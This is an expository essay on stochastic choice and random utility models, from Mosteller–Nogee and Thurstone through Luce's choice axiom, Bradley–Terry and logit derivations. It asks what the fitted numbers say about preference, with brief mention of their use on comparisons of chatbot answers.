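# What random utility and stochastic choice models take a preference to be

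## Why choices vary, and what a preference was supposed to be

A stochastic choice model describes mathematically how people choose. It gives each option a probability, whereas older theories of choice name the single option a person will take. In the best-known family, random utility models, each option's utility is a random quantity, and the person takes whichever option has the highest draw on that occasion. Economists use such models to study demand, psychologists use them to study judgment, and AI developers fit one of them to people's comparisons of chatbot answers. They all fit the model to a record of choices and get a set of numbers, which analysts commonly read as a measure of what people prefer. Whether that reading is right depends on why the choices varied and on what one means by a preference.

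### The textbook preference

In an economics textbook, a preference is a ranking of options. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. It must also be transitive, so someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water must rank tea above water. Economists call the set of options available on one occasion a menu. A person with a complete and transitive ranking chooses the highest-ranked option from any finite menu, so the ranking determines her choice unless options tie for first. Without a tie, she will choose the same option again if she faces the same menu tomorrow and her ranking has not changed.

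In this picture, utility is just a way to record a person's ranking of the options. The economist gives each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. Tea could get 3, coffee 2 and water 1, but 100, 2 and −5 would represent the same ranking equally well. This kind of utility is called ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters, so it makes no sense to ask how much more the person likes tea than coffee.

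Cardinal utility contains more information than ordinal utility. The economist may change the numbers only by multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes preserve comparisons of differences, so if the gap between tea and coffee is twice the gap between coffee and water on one scale, it is twice as large on every permitted scale.

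In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got the extra information from gambles. They proved that a person whose preferences over gambles obey certain axioms will choose the gamble with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* gives an example of how this turns choices into numbers. Two points on the utility scale can be set freely, so let $500 have utility 0 and $1,000 have utility 1. If someone is indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of $500 and a 60 per cent chance of $1,000, then $600 must have utility 0.6 for her. The step from $500 to $600 is therefore worth one and a half times as much to her as the step from $600 to $1,000.

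Assigning such numbers is not yet measurement, though. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) give the example of an experimenter who assigns the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four options. The equal spacing is so far an assumption, and it implies predictions about other choices the person would make. If those predictions fail, it is hard to know what the original numbers mean.

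### Asking the same question again

All of this presupposes that people have a ranking to represent, but they do not always choose as if they had one. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) began from the observation that a person's choices differ from one occasion to the next even when the circumstances seem the same in every relevant respect. They added that most economic theory had neglected this fact.

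Mosteller and Nogee took variation in choice into account when they tried out the von Neumann–Morgenstern method with real money at Harvard between February and May 1949. They reported the experiment in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), and *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) describes it as perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility. The subjects were Harvard undergraduates and Massachusetts National Guardsmen. Moscati counts fifteen of them, and Davidson and colleagues count fourteen who finished.

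Each subject received a dollar at the start of a session and gambled with it. The experimenters showed him a poker dice hand, such as 66431 (a pair of sixes), the prize for beating it, and the odds of winning. If he refused the bet, no money changed hands. If he accepted, he rolled five dice, and he won the prize if he beat the hand and lost five cents if he did not. The prizes ran from 2.5 cents to $5.07.

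To use the method, Mosteller and Nogee had to find bets to which a subject was indifferent, but it is not obvious how to recognize indifference from behavior. Moscati wonders whether an indifferent subject would dither, and for how long. Mosteller and Nogee borrowed a solution from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. They kept the hand fixed, varied the prize, and made each offer repeatedly. They called a subject indifferent at the prize where he accepted half the time.

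The arithmetic from there is short. Let winning nothing have utility 0 and losing five cents have utility −1, and let p be the chance of beating the hand. Indifference means that accepting has an expected utility of zero:

p · u(prize) − (1 − p) = 0, and therefore u(prize) = (1 − p)/p.

If a subject has one chance in six of beating the hand, the prize that makes him equally likely to accept or refuse the bet has a utility of 5. Mosteller and Nogee used hands with different odds to locate seven points on each subject's utility curve for money, in addition to the two they had fixed by convention.

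A textbook chooser in this experiment would have a threshold for each hand. He would refuse every offer below it and accept every offer above it, so his acceptance rate would jump from 0 to 1. Mosteller and Nogee took gradual change to be the norm, and they concluded that their subjects were "not so consistent about preference and indifference" as von Neumann and Morgenstern had postulated. One undergraduate was so erratic that they could find no curve for him, but the others wavered regularly enough for them to find one. The students tended to avoid risk, while the guardsmen tended to seek it. When Mosteller and Nogee used the curves to predict choices among more complicated bets, the predictions were in the right direction but less reliable than they had hoped.

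People also waver outside dice games with small stakes, and they do so even when they have had little time to change. Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, calls the fraction of reversals substantial whether the trials are minutes or days apart.

To describe findings like these, we need an account of choice that doesn't assume a fixed answer. An option's choice probability is the share of occasions on which a person chooses it from a given menu, or the share of people who choose it. For two options, Davidson and Marschak wrote P(a,b) for the probability that a person who must choose between a and b chooses a. In their terms, she absolutely prefers a to b if P(a,b) = 1, stochastically prefers a if the probability is between one half and 1, and is stochastically indifferent if it is exactly one half.

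They also saw the variation as a new way to arrive at cardinal utility. Their definition requires that u(a) − u(b) be at least as large as u(c) − u(d) exactly when P(a,b) is at least as large as P(c,d). The more reliably people choose one option over another, the larger the difference in utility counts as being. They admitted that the definition fails when a choice is certain. People always take six cents over five and always take a fortune over nothing, so the two differences in utility would have to be equal, which is absurd. Their theory therefore covers only options between which people sometimes waver.

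### Seventy out of a hundred

Suppose an analyst has a record of 100 comparisons between two options, A and B, and A was chosen in 70 of them. The choice probability of A is 0.7. At least three different situations would produce this record.

Perhaps one person made all 100 choices and always ranked A above B, but 30 times she misread a label or lost track of the odds and took B by mistake. She might equally have paid attention 40 times and guessed the other 60, choosing A in half of those guesses. This is the **error reading**, in which the person has one fixed ranking and sometimes fails to choose by it.

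On the **fluctuating-taste reading**, one person might have made all 100 choices without a mistake, each time taking the option she preferred at that moment. Her ranking changed with her mood or appetite, so she preferred A on 70 occasions and B on 30.

Or perhaps 100 people made one choice each. Seventy firmly prefer A, thirty firmly prefer B, and each would give the same answer every time. On this **disagreement reading**, all the variation comes from differences between people. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, give a version of it as one of the two possible interpretations of their subject, in which nobody has recorded the individual choices in a population and only the overall shares are known.

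The textbook ranking survives in all three cases, but they differ in how many rankings there are and whether the choices follow them. Nobody can tell from the figure of 70 which case produced it, though the difference matters to anyone who has to act on it. If a canteen can stock only one of the two options and decides on A, the person who errs does better than when she chose for herself, because she now gets her higher-ranked option all 100 times. The person with changing tastes gets the option she ranks lower that day on 30 days. Among the 100 people with firm views, 30 get their lower-ranked option every day.

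More data would partly resolve this. If the analyst asked the same 100 people again and tracked each person's answers, those with firm views would all repeat themselves. A person who chooses A with probability 0.7, independently each time, would give a different answer in 42 per cent of such repetitions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). But that rate would be the same whether she was making mistakes or changing her mind, and telling those two apart takes more elaborate experiments.

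Another possibility is that the person does not care which option she gets. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment in which subjects saw the same menus of lotteries up to five times. Before considering error, the analysis treats everything a subject ever chose from a menu as tied for best and tests whether the resulting pattern fits a single ranking with ties. The textbook account of preference allows ties, so some reversals may need no new theory. Indifference explains a 70–30 split less well than an even one, unless something other than preference biases how the person breaks ties.

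Real data can also mix the sources, with results that no single source would lead one to expect. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) works through a case in which one person's taste changes and she also makes mistakes. She chooses between five dollars for certain and an even chance of ten dollars or nothing, and she values x dollars at x^α. She prefers the sure five dollars when α is below 1 and the gamble when it is above 1. Her α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next, so she prefers the sure money 60 per cent of the time. Her mistakes become rarer as the difference in utility grows. Bhatia and Loomes calculated that she will choose the gamble 53 per cent of the time, because her preference for the gamble can be strong, and then she seldom makes a mistake, whereas her preference for the sure money is always slight and mistakes often overturn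 it. An observer who took her more frequent choice for her underlying preference would wrongly conclude that she usually prefers the gamble.

Error and disagreement can together have a similar effect. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an invented example with two people and three options, x, y and z. When offered x and y, the first person picks x 20 per cent of the time and the second picks it 70 per cent of the time. If their answers are pooled in equal parts without recording who gave which, x gets 45 per cent, so y looks like the favourite. When z is added to the menu, the first person picks x 30 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent, so x's pooled share rises to 55 per cent. The favourite seems to have switched from y to x, but only because the answers were pooled. The first person favours y on both menus, and the second favours x on both.

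### What to call a preference

So far the question has been what process produced the variation. This is a question of fact, though it may be hard to settle. It is easily confused with the question of which part of what is going on should be called a "preference", which facts about the process are not enough to answer.

Davidson and Marschak list several ways to deal with inconsistent choices, some of which involve claims about the person choosing. One can keep the theory as a standard of rational choice and attribute every deviation to the subject's error. One can blame the experimenter for treating two options as one, since a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes may not be the same thing to the subject. One can also call every inconsistency indifference, although Davidson and Marschak expected that indifference would then turn up everywhere. Any of these claims could be false of her.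 The remaining proposals are to define preference by choice probabilities, as Mosteller and Nogee had defined indifference, or to go further and build the probabilities into the axioms, as Davidson and Marschak did themselves. Saying that someone "stochastically prefers" A because she picks it 70 times in 100 only redescribes her record, so it is true whether her choices vary because she slips or because she changes her mind.

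A word defined this way may no longer mean what one expected. Mosteller and Nogee's rule, for example, is that a person who accepts a bet half the time is indifferent to it. But if his taste fluctuates, he may be eager for the bet on half the occasions, averse to it on the others, and never indifferent. If the same rule is applied to a population that splits evenly, the population counts as indifferent even if everyone in it has a firm view.

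Even full knowledge of the process would not settle how to define a preference. Suppose a physiologist established that a woman ranks A above B except when she is hungry, which is 30 per cent of the time. One could say that her preference is whatever ranking she has when she chooses, so she alternates between two preferences. One could also say that it is the 70–30 mixture, or that she really prefers A and hunger interferes. All three descriptions fit the same facts, but the last treats her choice of B as something close to an error rather than a change of taste.

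## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Mosteller and Nogee took their rule for indifference from Thurstone, who worked in psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In a typical psychophysics experiment, a subject repeatedly lifted two weights and reported which felt heavier. Thurstone later recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that he found it more interesting to ask his students at the University of Chicago which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. He tabulated the share of students who chose each option and looked for a theory that fit the whole table well enough to recover a few erased entries. He found one after many months and published it in 1927.

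### From a fluctuating impression to a distance

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone considers someone looking at a specimen of handwriting. He calls the process by which she registers how good it is the discriminal process, and leaves open whether it is mental, neural or chemical because the theory works the same way in each case. The process fluctuates, so the same specimen strikes her as a little better on one occasion and a little worse on another. The most common level of the process is the specimen's scale value. The standard deviation around that level is the specimen's discriminal dispersion, which is large if the specimen is hard to judge.

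When a person compares two specimens, each produces an impression, and she picks the one that seems better at that moment. Let S₁ and S₂ be the scale values (the mean impressions), σ₁ and σ₂ the dispersions (the impressions' standard deviations), and r the correlation between the two impressions. The first impression minus the second then has a mean of S₁ − S₂ and a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂). She picks specimen 1 whenever this difference is above zero. If the differences are normally distributed, how often she picks specimen 1 depends only on their mean divided by their standard deviation.

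Thurstone ran this calculation backwards. A table of the normal curve converts the observed choice probability into a number of standard deviations, x₁₂, and the law of comparative judgment follows:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Suppose A was chosen over B in 70 of 100 comparisons. Seventy per cent of a normal curve lies above zero when its mean is 0.524 standard deviations above zero, so A's scale value exceeds B's by 0.524 times the standard deviation of the difference. An even split gives a separation of zero, and a 90 per cent share gives 1.28. A unanimous choice would give an infinite separation, so the method has the same limitation as Davidson and Marschak's definition of utility differences.

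The 0.524 is in units of the spread of the difference between the two impressions, which cannot be worked out from the 70 per cent alone. Suppose both dispersions equal 1. If the impressions are uncorrelated, the separation is 0.74. It falls to 0.52 if r is 0.5 and rises to 0.91 if r is −0.5. Thurstone saw reasons for a correlation in either direction. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive, but an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, which makes r negative. For complicated things like handwriting he expected the net effect to be small, and he set r to zero.

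Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, also assumes that every stimulus has the same dispersion. With that dispersion as the unit, the law becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 · x₁₂. This is a random utility model in which each option has a fixed value plus a random term, and the typical size of that term is the same for every option. The logit formula has the same structure with a slightly different curve, and economists later wrote utility with added error in much the same way. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so its numbers are cardinal in the same sense as temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

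Case V's assumption of equal dispersions is substantial. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, each harder to judge than the one before, with dispersions in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. If B's scale value is 1 unit above A's and C's is 1.5 units above B's, judges will prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B equally often. An analyst using Case V would report two equal steps, although the second is 1.5 times as large as the first.

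Thurstone argued that, for a single observer, the normal curve was part of the definition of the scale rather than a further assumption. Nobody knows in advance how far apart two impressions are, so the theorist may space them so that the impressions of one specimen form a normal curve. The same spacing must then make the curves for the other specimens normal too, which it may fail to do. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone reported that most of his experiments came reasonably close but that certain stimuli did not fit.

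### One judge many times, or many judges once

The account so far describes what Thurstone called Case I, in which one person judges each pair often enough to yield a choice probability. This is practical for weights but hardly for a long list of offences, since 100 judgments on each of 171 pairs would total 17,100, and the subject would soon remember her earlier answers. In Case II, each member of a group judges each pair once. The equation stays the same, but the dispersion of a stimulus now includes differences between judges as well as any variation in each judge's own responses.

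Thurstone could space the scale so that one observer's impressions were normally distributed, but this did not guarantee that a group's impressions would be normal on the same scale. He saw that this had to be a new assumption. He thought it probably held for weights and was less certain about handwriting. He was willing to make it provided that the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen.

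Some algebra shows how much the single equation hides. Suppose each judge has her own average separation between A and B, and these separations vary normally across the group with mean D and standard deviation b. Suppose also that each judge's impressions of the difference vary around her own average with standard deviation w. The share choosing A will then be 70 per cent whenever

D = 0.524 · √(b² + w²).

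One answer from each judge cannot separate b, the disagreement between judges, from w, the wavering within each of them.

### The seriousness of offences

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone applied the theory to the seriousness of offences, which has no physical measure. He gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, ranging from vagrancy to homicide. The students had to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if necessary. He supplied definitions because some students in earlier trials had not known all the terms.

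The results were percentages. For example, 75.4 per cent of the students judged forgery more serious than bootlegging. Thurstone converted each percentage into standard deviations, assumed equal spreads to make the arithmetic manageable, and combined each offence's figures across all its comparisons. He set vagrancy, which the students judged least serious, at zero. All four sex offences ranked above every property offence, and rape ranked highest.

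At the top of the scale, rape ranks above homicide, but 56 per cent of the students underlined homicide when they compared the two directly. In Thurstone's model the option with the higher scale value must win more than half of the direct comparisons, whatever the dispersions are, so the scale does not fit this result. He suggested that the data might be unreliable, which is possible, since an evenly divided population would produce a margin that large in about one in twenty samples of 266.

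The model did better for most pairs. He estimated a separate dispersion for each offence, then used the results to predict the original shares. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and forgery 1.562, with dispersions of 0.438 and 0.613. The gap of 0.711 is 0.94 standard deviations of the difference, so the model predicts that 83 per cent of students would call seduction worse. The actual share was 82 per cent. Many predictions were closer than this, but some missed by 6 or 7 percentage points and a few by 8 or 9.

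Thurstone called the step from one judge to many "a weak point in the argument", and he offered this fit as the more convincing of two reasons to accept it. The fit supports using a normal curve to summarize the group's answers, but it is no evidence about whether wavering or disagreement produced them. Case V can also fit meaningless data. In the documentation for software that computes Thurstone scales, Revelle ran it on 100 random orderings and got a practically perfect fit. Random orderings give shares near 50 per cent everywhere, and a scale on which all the options are close together reproduces these closely. Many of the students' shares were far from 50 per cent, so their fit is better evidence for the normal curve than a fit to random orderings.

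*An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* put Case V to a harder test, because Thurstone had reason to think the group was split. He asked 239 undergraduates which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for every pair from a list of 21, and he kept the group mixed. Case V's predictions differed from the observed shares by only 3 percentage points on average. The average error was largest, at 6 points, for comparisons involving Jews. Fifteen per cent of the students were Jewish and prejudice against Jews was common among the others, so Thurstone thought the distribution of attitudes might be unusually wide or have two peaks.

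The students also answered 21 of the pairs twice, which could have shown how often individuals changed their answers. But Thurstone wanted to know how reliable the group's shares were, so he compared only those. The shares differed by about 2 percentage points on average between the first and second answers. Shares can stay that steady even when many students change their answers, as long as roughly equal numbers switch in each direction.

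Thurstone also proposed to measure a group's tolerance by how close together its scale values were. He reasoned that in a tolerant group, the share preferring one nationality to another would stay near 50 per cent. But the share would also be near 50 per cent in a group split into two equal factions, each fiercely prejudiced against the nationality the other prefers, so that group would also score as tolerant.

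Thurstone later used the dispersion explicitly to describe disagreement. In a 1952 lecture, also called *The Measurement of Value*, he imagined a politician whom some voters adore and others hate, running against a rival who is equally popular on average but arouses little feeling. The two split the vote evenly. If a second bland rival enters, the divisive politician still gets about half the vote and the bland ones get a quarter each, because his admirers stay with him however many rivals he has, while the voters who hate him split between the other two.

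Thurstone also came to doubt that group attitudes were generally normally distributed. He wrote that the assumption was "almost certainly not valid" for some things, such as artichokes and oysters. His newer method assumed a normal distribution only for one person's repeated judgments. Once those judgments had fixed the scale, he could check whether a population's tastes were normally distributed, lopsided or divided into two camps.

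### What a judgment of value could err from

If a subject calls a 100-gram cylinder heavier than a 105-gram one, the experimenter can show with a balance that she is wrong. Thurstone accordingly classed judgments of physical stimuli as correct or incorrect. He suggested that practice reduces the dispersions without making a light look any brighter, so that a practised subject gets more comparisons right. The psychophysicist knows the weights and has to find out only how finely the subject discriminates. No instrument measures the seriousness of an offence, so Thurstone had to infer both the seriousness of the offences and the students' discrimination from the same answers. If practice made a student more consistent, nobody could tell whether it had also made her more accurate.

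Thurstone still used the vocabulary of error. In the offences study he called the fluctuations "errors of observation" and the average perceived difference the "true" one. He was more careful in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, where he defined the scale value as the mean of many perceptions of the same stimulus. He also warned there against confusing the discriminal error with the ordinary error of observation, which is measurable in physical units.

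So the "error" is a distance from the person's own average, and showing that this distance is a mistake takes further argument. Someone in a lenient mood may find libel less serious than she usually does without misperceiving anything. In Thurstone's model, she always picks the offence that seems worse to her at that moment. The equation fits two readings of her choices equally well. Her preference may be the momentary impression, in which case her taste fluctuates and she never errs, or it may be the average, in which case she errs whenever the momentary order of the offences differs from the order of their averages.

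Even if there were an external standard of seriousness, such as the harm an offence does, an observer's distance from her own average would not measure error, because her average might be further from that standard than her judgment on an off day. Thurstone deliberately measured seriousness "as judged", and he allowed that the whole group might be quite wrong by an objective standard. For beauty, he rejected an external standard altogether, because he held that aesthetic value depends entirely on what goes on in the observer's mind.

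The average of a group is an even less plausible standard. A student who always ranks smuggling above perjury disagrees with her classmates, but being outnumbered does not show that she has misjudged anything. Group averages also change over time. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 students about seventy years later. The new scale values correlated with the old ones at 0.51. Stone considered the two sets remarkably similar, but each accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other. The value for bootlegging departed furthest from the old pattern. The students of 1927 lived under Prohibition, and it would be odd to say that they misperceived a value that the later students perceived correctly.

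A film could shift the averages within days. Thurstone had high school students compare the seriousness of offences before and after they watched a film about a gambler's life, and they judged gambling much more serious afterwards. In many of his film experiments, half of the effect remained six months later. He treated the shift as a change in the students' attitudes, and neither set of answers is obviously the correct one.

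A person can still make mistakes by her own standards, like the students who did not know the terms. Someone who underlines the wrong offence because she has misunderstood "embezzlement" would take her answer back once she learned what the word meant, just as she would if her pencil had slipped. Calling these answers errors doesn't require an objective scale of seriousness, only a judgment she would stand by if she understood the question and was paying attention.

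## Luce's choice axiom and the logit formula

Thurstone derived choice probabilities from impressions that nobody can observe. In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started with the probabilities themselves. He imposed one condition on them, the choice axiom, and derived a formula that gives each option a single number. Several different accounts of what a chooser is doing lead to the same formula, so a good fit does not show which account is true or what the numbers measure.

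### The axiom and the scale

Let p(x, M) be the probability of choosing option x from menu M. If S is a smaller menu within M, let p(S, M) be the probability that the choice from M is one of the options in S. The axiom requires that, for every option x in S,

p(x, M) = p(S, M) · p(x, S).

Suppose a restaurant serves three fish dishes and four meat dishes. Luce's axiom requires that the chance that a diner orders the cod equal the chance that she orders some fish dish, multiplied by the chance that she would order the cod if the restaurant served only fish. She need not decide in two steps, as long as the probabilities are the same as if she did.

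*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check. The axiom holds exactly when the odds between any two options are the same on every menu that contains both. Economists often call this independence from irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a person chooses A 35 per cent of the time, B 15 per cent and C 50 per cent when all three are available. The odds of A to B are 7 to 3. If C is no longer available, the odds must stay the same, so she will choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent.

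Luce's scale follows almost at once. Take M to be the menu of everything under study, and give each option the value v(x) = p(x, M). Rearranging the axiom then gives, for any smaller menu S,

p(x, S) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over all options y in S).

In the example the values are 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50, and they determine the choice probabilities on every menu. The values 35, 15 and 50 would give the same probabilities, because only the ratios matter. The values are therefore measured on a ratio scale, like weight, where one object is twice as heavy as another whether we use kilograms or pounds.

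The ratio 7/3 is only the odds of choosing A over B. It doesn't show that the person likes A 7/3 times as much as B, because we could replace each option's v with its square root, assume that people choose in proportion to the square of the new value, and get the same predictions. A would then have only about 1.53 times the value of B.

Most users of the model take the logarithm, u(x) = ln v(x), and call it utility. Luce's formula then becomes the logit formula:

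p(x, S) = e^u(x) / (sum of e^u(y) over all options y in S).

Multiplying every v by a constant adds a constant to every u, so only differences in utility matter.

Luce treats choice probabilities as basic. This derivation does not assume that utility is random, or even that the person has a utility. If A has a higher u than B, that means only that the person chooses A more often. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, contrasts the axiom, which constrains observable probabilities, with Thurstone's theory, which postulates an imaginary psychological process behind them.

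### Two options: the Bradley–Terry model

With two options the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with the v's as "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

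In the running example, A won 70 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 7 to 3, so the score difference is ln(7/3) = 0.847. A 90 per cent share gives a difference of 2.197. A unanimous choice gives an infinite difference, as it does in Thurstone's model.

Testing the model takes at least three options, because some score difference fits any share between 0 and 1 for a single pair. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that when the data consist of binary choices, the classical characterization relies on a condition called the product rule. This condition requires odds to multiply along a chain. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, the odds of A against C must be 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, so A must beat C 84.5 per cent of the time.

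Thurstone's Case V instead adds separations measured in standard deviations, and it predicts 85.3 per cent. Luce published a table showing that the two models make almost identical predictions for pairs. An experimenter would need roughly 8,000 comparisons of A with C to tell 84.5 from 85.3 per cent, even if she knew the other two probabilities exactly.

A model that Dawkins proposed in 1969 gives similar predictions through a quite different mechanism. Each option has a threshold, which is lower for more preferred options, and the chooser has a fluctuating level of excitation. If the level exceeds only one threshold, she takes that option. If it exceeds both, she picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, she waits for another draw. The model predicts that she chooses A over C 82 per cent of the time. Yellott observes that Dawkins's model, Case V and the choice axiom all fit Dawkins's large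 set of paired comparisons very well.

The Bradley–Terry model can still fail badly. Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only nine free numbers for all of them (ten scores, one of which can be set arbitrarily). Fang and colleagues point out that it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock–paper–scissors.

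### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to the axiom, raised by Gérard Debreu in 1960, concerns duplicate options. In the usual illustration, a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour, which she does not care about. She would presumably still take the train half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

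The axiom rules this out. The odds of the train to the red bus must stay at 1 to 1, and the odds of the red bus to the blue bus are also 1 to 1, because she has no reason to favour either. Each of the three must therefore have a probability of one third, so adding a bus that differs only in colour cuts the train's share from 50 to 33 per cent. With buses in nine colours, the train's share would be 10 per cent.

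The formula makes the opposite error when a duplicate disappears, predicting too many train riders. In Rodríguez's version, half the people take the train. Suppose the rest divide equally between the two buses, so that the odds of the train to the red bus are 2 to 1. If the company withdraws the blue bus, the formula keeps those odds and predicts that two thirds of the people will take the train, although the blue bus's passengers would surely board the red one.

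Under the axiom, the vote share of Thurstone's divisive politician would likewise fall from a half to a third if a second bland rival entered. Matějka and McKay explain in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that the formula distinguishes options in only one dimension, such as their payoff, so it cannot represent similarity between them. This limitation affects any menu with close substitutes, including a set of near-duplicate AI responses.

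Pooled data can also violate the axiom when people disagree, even if each person obeys it. Suppose one person picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and another does so 50 per cent of the time. If we pool their choices equally, A gets 70 per cent. When option C is added, the first person chooses A 9 per cent of the time, B 1 per cent and C 90 per cent, while the second chooses A and B 40 per cent of the time each and C 20 per cent. Each person's odds between A and B are unchanged, but the pooled shares of A and B are now 24.5 and 20.5 per cent, so the pooled odds have fallen from 7:3 to about 6:5.

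### Luce's defence, and what it leaves out

In 1977, looking back on the axiom after twenty years, Luce wrote that perhaps its greatest strength was as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the passage and took their title from it. Luce saw the axiom as the natural probabilistic version of a principle from the economist Kenneth Arrow, and so as a possible foundation for rational theories of social behavior. He was defending the axiom as a standard of good choice, which could stand even if people often fall short of it.

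Arrow's principle is hard to fault. Someone who chooses tea from a menu of tea, coffee and water should still choose tea when the water has run out. The commuter does not violate this principle. She is indifferent among the train and the two buses, so under a textbook ranking she may choose any of them. If she tosses a coin to decide between train and bus, and boards whichever bus comes first when the toss favors the bus, she breaks Luce's axiom without being unreasonable.

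Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that Luce's axiom combines two conditions. The options a person sometimes chooses from a menu must be the ones she ranks highest. She must also break ties consistently, so that her probabilities on a smaller menu are her probabilities on the larger one, rescaled to add up to 1. The condition on ties is what Luce's axiom adds to Arrow's principle, so one can accept the principle and still reject the axiom. The commuter meets the condition on ranking but fails the one on ties.

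The theorem also suggests another interpretation of the scores. Luce's original result assumed that each option has some chance of being chosen over every other. Without that assumption, a ranking first determines which options are tied for best, and the logit formula governs only the choice among them. A score difference of 0.847 would then mean that the person is indifferent between A and B but has a habit of picking A. That habit would explain a 70–30 split, which indifference alone does not, but the score would then not measure preference at all.

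### Highest utility with Gumbel draws

The formula also follows from a model in which utility is random. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found the derivation, which Luce and Patrick Suppes reported in 1965. As in Thurstone's Case V, each option has a fixed utility u(x) plus an independent random term, but the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below t is exp(−e^−t), and the density is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Statisticians also use the Gumbel distribution to describe the largest of many random quantities.

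Suppose each option has an alarm clock that rings at random moments, and the person takes the option whose clock rings first. If A's clock rings seven times an hour on average and B's rings three times, A's will ring first 70 per cent of the time. A third clock would sometimes ring before both, but the odds between A and B would stay at seven to three, as the axiom requires.

The race between clocks is equivalent to the Gumbel model. If Y is the random waiting time for a clock that rings once an hour on average, then −ln Y has a Gumbel distribution. A clock that rings v times an hour on average has a waiting time of Y/v. The option whose clock rings first has the highest −ln(Y/v), which equals ln v − ln Y, where ln v is the fixed utility and −ln Y is the Gumbel draw.

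Yellott proved that if the random terms are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces the axiom on menus of two and three options. He and the economist Daniel McFadden had separately proved weaker versions of this result, McFadden in 1974. Other distributions also work for pairs alone, though Yellott thought the known example was too complicated for anyone to want to base a theory of choice on it. So even paired-comparison data that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly would not establish that the random terms are Gumbel.

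If the random terms may be dependent, choices cannot identify their distribution. A good mood that raises the utility of every option by the same amount leaves every choice unchanged, so the data are compatible with an increase of any size.

Independence also causes the problem with the buses. Whatever makes the commuter like the red bus on a given morning should make her like the blue one too, but the model gives each bus a separate draw. The higher of two draws tends to exceed a single draw. For Gumbel draws the advantage is exactly ln 2, or about 0.693, which makes the odds 2 to 1 against the train.

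Yellott imagined someone choosing one drink from k identical servings each of coffee, tea and milk. Since every drink is duplicated equally, it seems reasonable that her chance of choosing coffee should not depend on k. He proved that, among models whose random terms are independent and drawn from the same distribution, only the Gumbel model guarantees this.

As with Thurstone's impressions, the person's preference could be either the total utility, which changes from one occasion to the next, or the fixed part u, with the random term as error. The disagreement reading also fits if each person draws her random terms once and keeps them for life. In that case u describes a typical level in the population, not any one person's utility. The algebra is the same under all three readings, and it gives no reason to expect Gumbel draws. Matějka and McKay complain that nobody has offered a clear economic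 or psychological justification for them.

### Trading utility against precision

One can derive the formula without any random utility. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a person whose utilities are fixed and who chooses the probabilities themselves. She maximizes

(sum of p(x) · u(x)) − (sum of c(p(x))),

where the first sum is her expected utility and c is a cost that depends on each probability. If the cost is λ · p ln p, it is lowest when she spreads her choices evenly and highest when she always takes the same option. At the best probabilities, moving a little probability from one option to another brings no gain, so u(x) − λ ln p(x) must be the same for every option. This makes p(x) proportional to e^(u(x)/λ), which is the logit formula.

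Let A have a utility of 0.847, B a utility of zero, and λ a value of 1. Measured against a coin toss, choosing A 70 per cent of the time costs 0.082 and choosing it every time costs 0.693:

| Probability of A | Expected utility | Cost of precision | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.424 | 0 | 0.424 |
| 70% | 0.593 | 0.082 | 0.511 |
| 100% | 0.847 | 0.693 | 0.154 |

She does best at 70 per cent, even though A is better for her every time.

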